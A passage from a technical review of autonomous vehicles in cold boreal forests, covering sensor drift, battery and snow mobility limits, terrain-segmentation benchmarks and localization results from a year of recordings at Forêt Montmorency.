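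Inertial units work without a view of the surroundings, but their readings drift with temperature. If a gyroscope registers a slow turn while the vehicle drives straight, the heading error grows steadily and the sideways position error grows with the square of time. At 1 m/s, a false turn of 0.01° per second shifts the estimated position about 31 m sideways after ten minutes.

Boxan and colleagues consider factory calibration insufficient where temperatures differ by more than 60 °C between seasons. At Montmorency, the temperature changed by 26 °C within one day in May. The team therefore kept the robot still for at least ten seconds before each run to measure the gyroscope's bias, the rotation it reports when there is none. This removes the error at the start of the run, but not any change as the sensor warms or cools during the run.

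A magnetic compass is poor at correcting heading drift near the magnetic pole, where the Earth's field points almost straight down and only its small horizontal part can turn the compass towards north. In a field of 57,000 nanotesla, the horizontal part is about 19,500 nanotesla where the field dips 70° below horizontal, and about 5,000 where it dips 85°. A sideways disturbance of 500 nanotesla, from the vehicle's motors or from electric currents in the aurora, would deflect the compass by 1.5° at the 70° dip and 5.7° at the 85° dip.

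### Battery loss and power draw

Cold slows the chemical processes in a battery and raises its internal resistance. The voltage available to the motors is

V = V₀ − I · r

where V₀ is the voltage at rest, I is the current and r is the internal resistance. Suppose a cell rests at 3.7 volts, must shut off below 3.0, and rises from 0.03 to 0.12 ohms in the cold. At 10 amperes its voltage falls from 3.4 to 2.5, and it shuts off with charge still inside. At 2 amperes it would stay near 3.5 and keep working.

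Diemand and Lever expected lithium-ion batteries to lose relatively little capacity in the cold, based on manufacturers' data and a test of a spacecraft cell. Soldiers in Alaska have since reported that drone batteries last half as long as usual or less. The prediction and the reports could both be correct, because a drone draws a large current from a small battery that cools quickly. The 2004 advice to insulate batteries, and to warm them before drawing much power, addresses this problem.

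The Montmorency robot had a 7.8 kWh lithium-ion battery and drew up to 300 amperes. It used twice as much power on tracks in winter as on wheels in summer, but the running gear, ground and temperature all changed at once, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. For the ground alone, Diemand and Lever report that resistance to motion commonly exceeds 5% of a vehicle's weight in shallow snow and can exceed 10% in deep snow.

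The effects of reduced battery capacity and higher power draw multiply. If cold cut capacity by a quarter and power draw doubled, the robot would run for 0.75 / 2, or 37.5%, of its summer time. On a round trip planned to use the full battery at summer consumption, it would run out of power well before the halfway point.

### Grip, sinking and ice

Snow depth alone does not predict whether a vehicle can move. In November the Montmorency robot drove easily on wheels through 40 cm of fresh snow, but in mid-April its wheels spun in snow of similar depth. Boxan and colleagues explain that the November snow held together well, so the wheels packed it into a firm base. The wet April snow was denser but less cohesive, and the wheels dug it out from beneath them.

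When the snow reached the chassis, the robot rested on its belly and neither wheels nor tracks could push it forward. It became partly stuck 62 times and had to rock back and forth to get free, mostly on uphill stretches during one January deployment, when it was running on tracks. Diemand and Lever wrote that predicting mobility requires both the depth and the strength of the snow, and that wheeled vehicles can cross only snow shallower than their ground clearance and wheel radius. The field results support the need for both measurements, but a camera or lidar measures the snow's surface and gives little direct information about its strength.

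Frozen lakes pose a similar problem. For solid freshwater ice, the 2004 report gives a minimum thickness for a slowly moving vehicle of

h ≈ 0.03 · √P

with h in metres and the vehicle's weight P in kilonewtons. A half-tonne robot needs about 7 cm and a five-tonne truck about 21 cm. Either needs roughly twice that to park for several hours. The vehicle must get the thickness from local measurements or temperature records, because the ice looks much the same from above.

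### Obstacles under the snow

The cold-regions laboratory studied hidden ground again in *Obstacle Detection and Quantification for Vehicle Mobility in Winter Conditions* (Vecherin, Shaker and Parker, 2020). The researchers placed test obstacles on a site and photographed them from a drone throughout the winter of 2017–18, starting in November on bare ground. They combined overlapping photographs into a map of surface height and searched it for abrupt changes in slope. They could then compare an obstacle's true height with the part that still showed above the snow.

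The method estimates the normal background from the height map itself and marks points that deviate too far from it. It does not use a neural network trained on particular obstacles. The operator sets the acceptable probability of a false alarm. On 10,000 points of empty ground, a setting of 1% would produce about 100 false marks and a setting of 0.01% about one, but with the stricter setting the method also misses more real obstacles.

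Because the method adjusts to each scene, a change from brown ground to white does not by itself invalidate it. However, it can detect only obstacles that disturb the surface. A log that leaves no bump in the snow does not appear in the height map, so no threshold can detect it. Vecherin and colleagues also noted that building height maps from photographs is difficult on flat, uniform snow and took too much computation for real-time use over large areas. Diemand and Lever had called the interaction of snow and obstacles "essentially unknown". The 2020 work made one part of that interaction measurable from the air, on a prepared site.

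### How a sensor fault becomes a distribution shift

The distributions P and Q describe the sensor readings a model receives, so a fault can change Q even when the forest stays the same. The car detectors in Michigan were trained on scans without snowflakes and then received scans in which up to 28% of the points were snow. Filtering restored part of their performance because it made the inputs more like the training data.

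Some sensor faults, such as extra points in a lidar scan, a blue tint in an image or a constant gyroscope error, leave the useful information in place. They can be severe for a model that was not trained on them, but engineers can filter them out, correct them or add examples to the training data. Retraining cannot recover information that a fault has destroyed. For example, a safe road and a snow-covered ditch can both be pure white in an overexposed image, which leaves the model no basis for distinguishing them. At best, the vehicle can learn to recognise that the image is useless and rely on something else.

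Hardware failure and distribution shift can both contribute to a single breakdown. For example, when cold disables a camera's exposure control, the camera produces a white image that is out of distribution for the network that processes it.

### What chamber and single-sensor tests miss

A laboratory test can isolate one kind of weather and establish a limit for one sensor in it. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a fog-chamber experiment that checked whether a 903-nanometre lidar still measured the correct range to an object at a known distance. The researchers used the result to predict the minimum visibility at which the lidar would work. Such a test leaves out the snow that settles on objects, which in the road recordings changed detection more than airborne snow did.

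It also leaves out combinations of conditions. Diemand and Lever explain that rubber mounts stiffen in the cold and pass on more vibration, while solder and wire insulation become brittle. A circuit board might survive separate tests in a cold chamber and on a shaking table, then crack when exposed to cold and vibration together on a frozen track. At Montmorency, battery module failures ended three deployments early. Boxan and colleagues attribute the failures to unusual temperatures combined with stronger vibration than the vehicle normally experienced. Conditions in the rover trial changed from dry cold to snowfall, strong wind, 24 hours of rain and then patches of ice. The rover's external sensors could withstand snowfall, but the weather exceeded some of the system's design limits, and the team had not allowed for the changes in traction.

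Combined conditions also make backup sensors less useful. If a camera and a lidar each failed 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would fail at once 0.25% of the time. If the same blowing snow disabled both, that could rise to nearly 5%.

Field trials include these interactions, but separating them is hard, as Boxan and colleagues acknowledge. The trials also used particular vehicles at a few sites. Finding the broken part afterwards can be difficult too, because a cracked connection may work again once warm. Diemand and Lever therefore recommended diagnosing faults in the cold, if necessary by swapping subsystems one after another until the fault disappears.

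## Terrain-recognition models tested on new places and seasons

Before a planner can use a camera image, a model has to identify which parts of it are grass, trunk, water or snow. Researchers can test this step without a vehicle by training a model on recordings from one place and scoring it on recordings from another. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but their results are hard to interpret. A score can fall because the terrain is new or because the two datasets use different labels or cameras.

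### How models label terrain and how researchers score them

The task is called semantic segmentation. People assign a class by hand to every pixel in a set of images, and a neural network learns to reproduce their labels. The network's encoder turns an image into a grid of numbers that summarise the colour, texture and shape around each location. Its decoder uses those numbers to calculate a score for every class at every pixel, and each pixel gets the class with the highest score. Some newer networks instead outline whole regions and choose a class for each. Lidar networks label 3D points in much the same way.

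The usual measure of success is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For a single class,

IoU = correct / (correct + missed + false)

Here, "correct" counts the pixels of the class that the model labelled correctly, "missed" counts those that it gave another label, and "false" counts pixels of other classes that it wrongly gave this one. Averaging over the classes gives the mIoU. Take an invented image of 1,000 pixels:

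| Class | Pixels | Correct | Missed | False | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 800 | 790 | 10 | 70 | 790/870 = 90.8% |
| Trunk | 150 | 120 | 30 | 10 | 120/160 = 75.0% |
| Water | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 10/50 = 20.0% |

The model labelled 92% of pixels correctly, but its mIoU is 61.9% because it labelled most of the water as snow. Water covers little of the image but counts for a third of the score.

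Real scores vary between classes in a similar way. Pascual-Hernández, Calvo-Palomino and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report for ICRA 2026 GOOSE 2D Fine-Grained Semantic Segmentation Challenge*, report 94.2% for vegetation and 91.1% for terrain, but 58.8% for water and 26.9% for animals. They note that water and animals are underrepresented in the data.

### The main off-road datasets

RUGD, published in 2019, contains 7,456 labelled images from trails, streams, parks and villages, with 24 classes. RELLIS-3D followed in 2020 with 6,235 labelled images in 20 classes and labelled lidar scans. Its classes include mud and rubble, which *OffRoadTranSeg* (2021) notes are missing from RUGD. A ground robot recorded all the RELLIS-3D data at one site, Texas A&M University's Rellis campus. According to the class counts in *COARSE* (2025), trees cover 39% of RUGD but 15% of RELLIS-3D, where grass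 and sky together make up 64%. Water covers less than 1% of either dataset.

GOOSE, a German dataset from 2024, covers 162 km of grassland and woods. GOOSE and its extension, GOOSE-Ex, contain more than 13,000 images from four camera setups, labelled in 56 fine classes or 11 broad ones. WildScenes covers 21 km of forest near Brisbane, Australia. In their survey of multi-season recordings, Boxan and colleagues list GOOSE as off-pavement only and WildScenes as both off-pavement and off-trail, but describe the seasonal changes in WildScenes as minimal.

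None of the four datasets comes from boreal forest, and the sites in Texas and Queensland have essentially no winter. Snow is scarce even in multi-season training sets, so *Diffusion-Based Image Augmentation for Semantic Segmentation in Outdoor Robotics* (2025) treats it as a rare surface and adds it to existing images. The Forêt Montmorency recordings contain plenty of snow, but their reference data give the vehicle's position, not terrain labels.

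Two other datasets, ORFD and ORAD-3D, label each pixel only as ground a vehicle can cross or as everything else. *ROD* (2025) describes ORFD as covering woodland, farmland, grassland and countryside in sun, rain, fog and snow, from bright light to darkness. This variety makes ORFD useful for testing models in conditions they have not seen.

### Scores on unfamiliar scenes

In *OT-Drive*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) divided both datasets by weather, time of day and road type. They called a test scene "unknown" if its combination of the three was absent from training. A snowy track at night could be unknown to a model trained on snowy tracks by day and bare tracks at night, so the test does not necessarily show how a model performs on snow if it was trained without any.

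They compared four networks. OFF-Net and M2F2-Net combine the camera image with surface normals, which the software calculates from lidar to show which way each patch of ground faces. ROD uses only the image. OT-Drive, their own network, uses both inputs. Each cell in the table gives the mIoU on known scenes, then on unknown ones.

| Network | Trained and tested on ORFD | Trained and tested on ORAD-3D | Trained on ORFD, tested on ORAD-3D |
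|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.3% → 68.4% | 88.3% → 85.8% | 88.2% → 72.9% |
| M2F2-Net | 91.3% → 69.0% | 89.6% → 86.7% | 88.0% → 75.8% |
| ROD | 93.7% → 88.8% | 77.3% → 69.4% | 80.7% → 75.7% |
| OT-Drive | 95.4% → 95.2% | 90.9% → 89.9% | 89.7% → 89.8% |

OFF-Net and M2F2-Net lost more than 22 points on ORFD's unknown scenes but less than 3 on ORAD-3D's. One likely reason is that ORFD's training set is smaller, with 8,300 images from 21 scenes compared with 40,000 from 102 in ORAD-3D's. But ORFD has only two unknown scenes, with about 700 images in total, so a single unusual place could account for much of the drop.

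Moving to another dataset hurt OFF-Net less than an unfamiliar combination of conditions did. On ORAD-3D's known scenes, OFF-Net scored almost the same whether it had trained on ORFD or ORAD-3D. Its score on the unknown scenes was 13 points lower after training on ORFD. However, the two datasets may be unusually compatible, because Chen Min, a co-author of *OT-Drive*, was the lead author of the papers that introduced both.

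The networks failed in different conditions depending on their sensors. In the example images, the networks that used surface normals did well at night but struggled on snow, while the camera-only network did the opposite. On gravel and dirt roads, the older networks often misjudged flat ground, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the flat areas in the training set.

In *Multi-resolution and multi-domain analysis of off-road datasets for autonomous driving*, Mayuku, Surgenor and Marshall cross-compared networks trained on a public off-road dataset and on their own dataset. They found limits to how well the networks transferred, even though the two environments were nominally similar.

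Lidar-based models also have this problem. Mathur, Chapoutot and Filliat (2025) observe in *Improving Domain Generalisable LiDAR Semantic Segmentation In Off-Road Environments with Auxiliary Tasks* that most methods for labelling 3D points target structured environments and do not carry over to off-road ground.

### What foundation-model features contribute

A foundation model has learned from a very large and varied collection of images, so its encoder may produce useful features for scenes that the off-road training set lacks. ROD tests this idea by leaving a pretrained encoder unchanged ("frozen") and training only a small decoder on off-road images.

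On ORFD, ROD lost 4.9 points on unknown scenes, almost 80% less than OFF-Net (23.8) and M2F2-Net (22.3). ROD also differs from these older networks in leaving out surface normals, which may explain part of the improvement.

ROD's advantage did not carry over to ORAD-3D, where it scored lower than both older networks on known scenes and its score dropped more on unknown ones. When the networks were trained on ORFD and tested on ORAD-3D, ROD again had the smallest gap between known and unknown scenes, but this was because it did worse on the known scenes. Its score on unknown scenes was almost identical to M2F2-Net's.

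OT-Drive uses an encoder pretrained on images and their captions. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version with this encoder but without the network's three new components. Its score fell from 92.1% on ORFD's known scenes to 73.1% on the unknown ones, so the pretrained encoder was not enough to close the gap.

Adding "scene anchors" raised the score on unknown scenes to 94.1%. The software estimates the weather, time of day and road type from the image, then uses those estimates to blend text descriptions stored in numerical form. The blend guides the labelling and can represent snow at night even if the training set showed snow only by day. But the list of conditions is fixed in advance, so a whiteout that fits none of the descriptions would still be represented as a mixture of them.

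### From summer to winter

The clearest test of summer-trained models in winter uses rural roads rather than forest tracks. *SnowyLane* (2025) trained lane detectors on 10,000 summer frames and tested them with different amounts of snow. In summer, the detectors located lanes with accuracies between 0.82 and 0.92, both in the image and in 3D space. With a little snow, accuracy in the image stayed high, but performance in 3D fell by about 90%.

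Every road had two lanes of a fixed width, and the detectors had learned this pattern in summer, so they could still place plausible lines in the image. The white roadside posts had stood out against green vegetation but were now indistinguishable from the snow. Forest tracks have no standard width, so a detector there might lose the route in the image as well.

Poor visibility can lower scores even when the location stays the same. On an off-road test track, *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) found that darkness lowered the networks' mIoU by about 1 to 6 points. When a pickup truck raised dust in front of the vehicle at night, the drop grew to between 9 and 21 points, and the best networks scored about 75%. The drop depended heavily on the network's design. Blowing snow also hides part of the scene, but these figures do not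 measure how much it would lower scores.

### Packed snow, virgin snow and ice

A supply vehicle needs more than a general "snow" label, since packed snow can be a good road and loose snow can trap it. In *Winter Terrain Classification*, Welling, Meyer and colleagues (2021) photographed real winter surfaces and compared several classical and deep-learning methods for distinguishing packed snow, virgin snow and ice in the images. They also collected lidar and spectral measurements but left them out of this first analysis.

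The classifiers identified the surface with just over 70% accuracy. Always choosing the most common class is a better baseline than guessing at random among the three classes, which would score 33%. If 60% of the photographs showed packed snow, for example, always choosing packed snow would score 60%.

Welling and colleagues cross-validated the classifiers on part of the project's own data. In cross-validation, researchers train on some examples and test on the rest, usually repeating this with different splits. The result shows that photographs carry some information about the surface, at least under the conditions the team recorded, but not how the classifier would do in another region, with another camera or under a different sky. If photographs of the same patch of ground end up in both the training and test sets, the classifier can also score well by recognising the patch. Holding back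 whole sites or days would be a stricter test.

The project's driving tests were more unusual. The team used vehicles from three military weight classes and a modified Jeep to measure pulling force, resistance, acceleration and braking on the surfaces, and recorded the snow's density, temperature and, where possible, strength. Such measurements could connect a terrain label to what a vehicle can do on that terrain. The label alone may be too coarse, since the November and April snow at Montmorency could both pass for virgin snow in a photograph, but the robot's wheels gripped one and dug into the other.

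### When the test itself lowers or raises the score

Mismatched label sets can produce errors even when the terrain hasn't changed. A model trained on RUGD has no "mud" class, so it gets every mud pixel in RELLIS-3D wrong, even if it predicts "dirt" and the vehicle would handle both the same way. Class definitions can also differ. GOOSE uses "forest" where individual trees can't be distinguished, and labels trunks and crowns separately in the foreground. A model trained to label all of these "tree" would score lower because of a distinction that may not affect the route.

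Researchers can merge classes until the class lists match, as *COARSE* does by putting mud, dirt, sand and mulch under "ground". Merging makes the test fairer but also easier. If snow and water in the invented image become one class called "open ground", the 40 pixels of water labelled as snow count as correct, and the mIoU rises from 61.9% to 85.2% although the model is no better.

Published scores on RELLIS-3D differ by a similar amount. HyperAI's *Semantic Segmentation On Rellis 3D Dataset* lists 48.8% for HRNet+OCR in the dataset's original benchmark. *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) merged the labels into six groups and reports 66.8% for OCRNet, a closely related network, but only 27.8% for the "bumpy" group. Training differences may explain part of the 18-point gap, but the gap is not simply a measure of progress, because the labels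 also differ. In *Cross-Dataset Evaluation of Visual Semantic Segmentation Models for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Pascual-Hernández, Paniego and colleagues trained models on RELLIS-3D, GOOSE and both together, with the original labels and with a shared, coarser set, so the effect of the labels can be examined separately.

The format of a model's training labels can also affect its score. Hoefs, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-VTP*, tested a traversability network called SAM-TP on synthetic scenes, using a version of IoU for graded labels between 0 and 1. It scored 0.667 with the settings its developers had released and 0.908 after retraining on the synthetic dataset. Some of this gap may reflect label format rather than a failure to generalise, because the developers had trained the original on yes-or-no labels. When Hoefs and colleagues trained their own network on yes-or-no versions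 of the same synthetic labels, its score fell by 0.181, although the terrain had not changed.

The label format does not explain the whole gap. Ordinary IoU needs only a yes or no for each pixel, and yes-or-no training slightly improved their network's score on it. Yet the released SAM-TP scored 0.678 on this measure, against 0.854 after retraining. That difference must have another cause, such as the unfamiliar images or different criteria for traversable ground.

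A new camera can also lower the score. A trunk 30 cm wide at a distance of 20 m spans 15 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, but fewer than 5 if the focal length is 300. Colour, exposure and mounting height differ as well. *Excavating in the Wild* (2024) argues that many early off-road datasets were too small and uniform to train networks that work on a different robot. If the supply vehicle will carry the new camera, the lower score is relevant to its use, but it is little evidence of how the forest affects the model. Recording the same track with both cameras would separate the camera's effect from the forest's.

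Near-duplicate frames, by contrast, make a model look better than it is. RUGD labels every fifth video frame, so at 15 frames per second, a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel only 33 cm between labelled images. If researchers split such images randomly into training and test sets, most test images have a near-duplicate in the training set, and a model can do well by remembering the place. *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation* (2025) avoids this on RELLIS-3D by training on four drives and testing on a fifth, although all five took place at the same site.

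*A Data-Centric Approach to 3D Semantic Segmentation of Railway Scenes* (2025) reports an extreme case from railway lidar, in which the IoU for buffer stops, the barriers at the end of a track, was 93.9% on the validation data and below 1% on the test set. The paper attributes this gap to sparse test data and to training and validation scans that were too alike.

Similar frames also make small differences look more certain than they are. Hoefs and colleagues estimated that treating 24 consecutive views of one scene as independent would have inflated the statistical significance of their results about threefold.

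Scores usually drop somewhat even when nobody deliberately introduces a shift. The GOOSE entry by Pascual-Hernández and Calvo-Palomino's team scored 74.8% on the validation images and 69.6% on the test set. *Technical Report for ICRA 2025 GOOSE 2D Semantic Segmentation Challenge* (2025) reports a drop from 88.8% to 84.5% in the previous year's contest. Developers choose their settings using validation scores, which tends to make those scores optimistic. A drop of four or five points on a new dataset is therefore weak evidence that the terrain is the problem. The drop of more than 22 points on ORFD is stronger evidence because the labels and dataset stayed the same, but it comes from only two scenes.

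### Why a lower score need not mean a worse drive

Like a plain error rate, mIoU gives no extra weight to the mistakes that matter most to the vehicle. A model that confuses bushes with trees along the whole edge of a track loses many points, although the vehicle will avoid both. The score also ignores distance, although the vehicle can correct a mistake about ground 60 m away as it gets closer and has little time to correct one about ground 3 m away.

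Hoefs and colleagues compared scores with actual driving. On the synthetic scenes, their own network scored only slightly higher than the retrained SAM-TP (0.924 against 0.908). They then ran both on a small wheeled robot with the same planner and controller. On a paved course with mixed surfaces and vegetation, the planner found no usable path in 32.4% of its cycles with SAM-TP and 9.9% with the new network. The robot covered 7.3 m per run with SAM-TP and 15.8 m with the new network. The new network also received depth measurements, so the trial compared complete systems rather than the networks alone.

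On rough, overgrown ground, the planner again failed to find a path more often with SAM-TP (20.6% of cycles) than with the new network (3.0%). But the new network's advantage in distance and speed was no longer consistent across pairs of runs. The robot's chassis kept catching on tufts of grass, and ground clearance had become the limiting factor. The distances there are also uncertain because the robot had no wheel counters. The researchers calculated its travel from the commanded speed, so spinning its wheels on a tuft counted as forward travel.

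## A year of sensor recordings from one boreal forest

An autonomous vehicle needs to know its position as well as recognise terrain. Testing this ability, called localization, requires recordings of whole drives and an independent record of the vehicle's true position, and few such recordings cover a northern winter. The Université Laval group recorded a set at Forêt Montmorency between November 2024 and early November 2025 and released it as the FoMo dataset. The group then tested localization by replaying the recordings through nine programs, so that all nine processed data from the same snow, turns and collisions.

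### Routes, sensors and reference positions

The robot covered 64 km in 60 runs on six routes, each named after a colour. Red is a 300 m paved loop among buildings. Blue, Yellow and Orange mix roads with unpaved forest tracks, and Yellow and Orange are about 2 km long. Green and Magenta are off-trail. Green climbs and descends steeply through dense vegetation, and Magenta crosses the rocks and creek of a quarry. The robot carried a 128-beam lidar, a rotating radar, a forward-facing stereo camera, a rear camera, inertial units and wheel counters. A person drove the robot on most runs.

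Each route has recordings from nine to twelve dates. In the dataset paper, Boxan and colleagues explain that deep snow made the usual Green route too steep on the two snowiest dates, so the robot took an alternative. Melting snow in April limited it to the easier routes, and battery trouble cut short the visits in early January and May. The recordings therefore leave out some of the conditions the robot could not handle.

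Three satellite receivers on the robot supplied the reference positions. They were only 0.8 to 1.15 m apart, too close together to measure the robot's orientation reliably. A height error of 5 cm between two antennas 0.9 m apart tilts the calculated orientation by about 3°. Over 100 m, that tilt becomes an error of 5.6 m, which could exceed the drift the team wanted to measure. The team therefore used only the positions and needed a drift measure that did not depend on orientation.

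### Measuring drift and counting failures

The simplest measure would lay the estimated path over the true one and average the distance between them. But a heading error of 2° at the start of a 2 km drive puts the end of the path 70 m off, even if the software makes no further mistakes. Boxan and colleagues instead cut each drive into overlapping windows whose end points are 100 to 300 m apart in a straight line. For each window they do the following:

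1. They take the second half of the previous window and find the shift and rotation that best fit the estimated path to the true one there.
2. They apply the same shift and rotation to the estimated path in the current window.
3. They measure how far its end lies from the true end, and divide by the straight-line length of the window.

If the estimated path ends 7.2 m from the true end of a 200 m window, the drift is 3.6%. The final figure is the average drift over all windows. Because the paths are realigned for each window, an early error does not carry over into later ones.

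The failure rate is separate from drift. A run fails if the program's output stops before 95% of the drive's duration has passed. A program that keeps running with a wildly wrong position has high drift but has not failed. The drift averages exclude failed runs, so neither number is enough alone. Suppose two programs each drift 2% on eight easy runs, but on two hard runs one drifts 30% each time and the other crashes both times. The first averages 7.6% drift with no failures, and the second averages 2% with a failure rate of 20%.

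The team borrowed terms from the mechanics of materials to describe such behaviour. A *disturbance* is a short event such as a collision, and a *stressor* is a lasting condition such as snow cover or an unfamiliar sensor. A *fragile* system fails soon after a disturbance or under stress. A *robust* system keeps working, with an error that grows less than proportionally over time. A *resilient* system recovers, as when a vehicle slips on ice and loses its position, then recognises a junction and corrects itself. In practice, the team calls a program fragile when its output ends early. It uses the other terms for general patterns, because several stresses usually act at once in a forest.

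### Drift over the whole year

The baseline program calculated distance from the wheel counters and direction from the inertial unit, without using camera, lidar or radar. Its drift averaged 3.6%. Drift was lowest on the paved Red loop and highest on the off-trail routes, at 5.6% on Green and 5.4% on Magenta, where the robot slipped on steep ground and hit obstacles.

Snow depth did not determine how badly the baseline drifted. In a separate analysis of the Yellow route, Boxan and colleagues measured drift of 4.6% in March, when the snow was deepest, and 15.3% on one day in January. On that day the robot got stuck several times in fresh snow, and its spinning tracks registered as travel.

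All the lidar programs did better than the baseline on average, while most of the radar and camera programs did worse. Across all the programs that sensed the surroundings, the average drift was 10 percentage points above the baseline. The table compares the team's results with errors published for the same program on other data, or for a similar program in the baseline's case.

| Program | Main sensors | Drift at Montmorency | Published drift elsewhere |
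|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Wheels, inertial unit | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| KISS-ICP | Lidar | Below 1% | 0.61% |
| 2Fast-2Lamaa | Lidar, inertial unit | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| ORORA | Radar | 13% | 4.05% |
| cuVSLAM | Stereo camera | 8.7% | 0.29% |
| ORB-SLAM3, without loop closure | Stereo camera, inertial unit | About 26% | 0.6% |

The last two columns are not strictly comparable because the published figures come from other vehicles, such as cars on city streets and a small drone, and use somewhat different drift measures. Even the baseline's error was almost four times as high as in the earlier study. Boxan and colleagues attribute this to rough ground and the robot's skid steering, which makes its wheels slide in every turn. No learned model or stored map was involved.

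The other radar program, Radar Teach and Repeat, failed in 17% of runs, more than any other odometry program, mostly because of the ground strikes at the creek crossing. On Orange, its drift was 22 points above the baseline because it lost track of direction, even with a gyroscope. DROID-SLAM, which estimates motion with a neural network, drifted more than 13% and did worse than the baseline on all six routes. Its failures came from a night deployment.

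### What the forest did and what the season added

The paved Red loop offers a partial check on these results, because the robot, sensors and drift measure were the same there. Radar Teach and Repeat and all three camera programs drifted more than the baseline even on Red, so the forest cannot be the only cause. Moving them to a new robot and new sensors probably contributed, although the baseline was also hardest to beat on pavement, where wheels slip least.

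To isolate the effect of season, the team compared summer, autumn and winter on Yellow and Orange, which have few buildings. It used about 20 km of data, divided equally, and cut the drives into 10 m windows so that it could match errors to individual images. At that scale, jitter in the reference positions makes the paths hard to align, so the team compared only the lengths of the estimated and true paths. This measure ignores direction, so a program that reported driving straight through a bend could still get a perfect score.

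The baseline's median error was below 0.9% in summer and 1.8% in both autumn and winter. Since the error was as high in autumn as in winter, deep snow cannot be the only reason for the increase. WILN, a lidar program from the Laval group, stayed below 0.6% in all three seasons. The radar programs' errors changed relatively little. Among the camera programs, cuVSLAM and DROID-SLAM became much less accurate after summer, whereas ORB-SLAM3 performed about the same in summer and autumn.

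Boxan and colleagues conclude that lidar and radar are robust to the seasons and that cameras are sensitive to them, but the evidence for robustness is stronger for lidar than for radar. The team treated a difference between two seasons as significant only if the median error in one lay outside the middle half of the errors in the other. That range shows how much the errors vary, not how precisely the team knows the median, so the test can miss a real seasonal change when a program's errors are widely scattered. Radar also drifted a lot in every season, so its consistency would be of little use to a supply vehicle.

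### How snow removes the features that measure forward motion

A camera program estimates motion by following small, distinctive points, called features, from one image to the next. ORB-SLAM3 finds them with ORB, a hand-designed detector that looks for corners where brightness changes sharply. Features near the vehicle are most useful for measuring how far it has moved forward.

The geometry of a simple camera shows why. A point at distance Z ahead and at distance s from the line the camera is travelling along appears at

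f · s / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000, the camera is 1 m above the ground, and the vehicle moves forward 10 cm. A pebble on the ground 5 m ahead moves from 200 to 204.1 pixels below the centre. A trunk 50 m ahead and 5 m to the side moves from 100 to 100.2 pixels. If the software can locate a feature only to within half a pixel, it can measure the pebble's movement but not the trunk's.

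A stereo camera has a similar problem with distance. If its lenses are 12 cm apart, a half-pixel error in matching the two images changes the calculated distance by about 10 cm at 5 m, but by about 10 m at 50 m. Distant features remain useful for measuring turns, because a turn shifts near and far points by about the same amount in the image.

In summer, 56% of the ORB features were in the lower half of the image, where the ground is. In winter only 1.8% were, because the smooth snow had no corners to detect, and the remaining features were on the conifers along the road. For cuVSLAM, which uses a different detector, the share in the lower half fell from 74.5% to 0.8%.

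DROID-SLAM uses a neural network rather than a hand-designed corner detector. The network assigns a confidence to each part of the image, and the share of that confidence in the lower half fell from 41% to 2.9%. The program also keeps an image for its calculations only if it differs enough from the last one kept. At one spot on the road, it kept 25 images in ten seconds in summer and only one in winter.

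The fewer features a program found on the ground, the larger its error in distance travelled. ORB-SLAM3's error was below 1% when it found close to 2,000 ORB features in the lower half of its images over a window, and rose steeply when it found fewer than 500. cuVSLAM's error was below 1% with more than 175 features per image and above 7% with fewer than 50. DROID-SLAM's error exceeded 30% when its network assigned low confidence to the lower half of the image.

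Two observations suggest that the lack of texture on untouched snow causes the drift, and that these correlations don't just reflect something else about winter, such as poor light. First, DROID-SLAM had high confidence in the lower half of some winter images, and its error on those images was low. Most of them showed rough snowbanks, ploughed roads or the tracks of earlier vehicles. Second, the rear camera, which looked back at the robot's own tracks, lost fewer ORB features in winter. A backward-facing camera might therefore partly remedy the drift, though fresh tracks don't help a robot recognise the place next season.

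Other sensors can reduce the errors caused by missing texture, which retraining cannot restore. In winter, the largest median error was 2.5% for ORB-SLAM3, which used an inertial unit as well as the stereo camera. With only the stereo camera, it was 7.4% for cuVSLAM and 43.7% for DROID-SLAM. The programs differ in other ways, so the inertial unit may explain only part of the gap.

### How false loop closures bend a path

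To close a loop, the software adds a constraint requiring that its two position estimates for the recognised place agree. It then adjusts the whole path to satisfy all the constraints as well as possible, a step called pose graph optimisation. In simplified form, it chooses the positions that minimise

Σ (disagreement / uncertainty)²

where the sum runs over all the constraints from odometry and loop closure. A constraint with a small stated uncertainty pulls hard on the path.

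For example, two points might be 300 m apart on a straight forest road. Odometry measures the distance correctly, with an uncertainty of 10 m, but the place-recognition program wrongly matches them as the same place, with an uncertainty of 1 m. The estimate that best fits both measurements puts the points about 3 m apart.

This kind of error ruined the results of Navtech-Radar-SLAM, which adds loop closure to the ORORA radar program. Its place-recognition method, ScanContext, reduces each scan to a compact description of the vehicle's surroundings. The software accepts a match if the similarity between two descriptions passes a fixed threshold, which it does not adjust when every stretch of road looks alike.

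On the Red loop, which has distinct buildings, the program reported 14 loop closures where the team expected 12, and its drift fell by 3.6 points. On the other 48 runs it reported 9,860 loop closures, nearly all of them false. Across all the Orange runs, it reported about 3,700 where the team expected nine, which raised the drift by 83 points. Drift rose by an average of 44.2 points over the six routes.

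A low rate of false matches is enough to cause this when true matches are so rare. If a drive produces 1,000 scans and the software compares every pair, it makes about 500,000 comparisons. If it wrongly accepted one pair in a thousand, it would produce about 500 false loop closures on a drive that might revisit one or two places.

A stricter threshold would reject more false matches, but also some true ones. If coarse 2D radar scans of two different stretches of forest road are as similar as scans from two visits to the same stretch, no threshold can separate true matches from false ones. Boxan and colleagues found that place recognition worked poorly in every season, so the failure came from the forest itself rather than from winter. They conclude that the forest's uniformity masked any further effect of snow.

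DROID-SLAM also produced thousands of false loop closures, but they barely changed its path because its network assigns each one a confidence. In the 300 m road example, raising the uncertainty of the false match from 1 m to 100 m would leave the two points 297 m apart.

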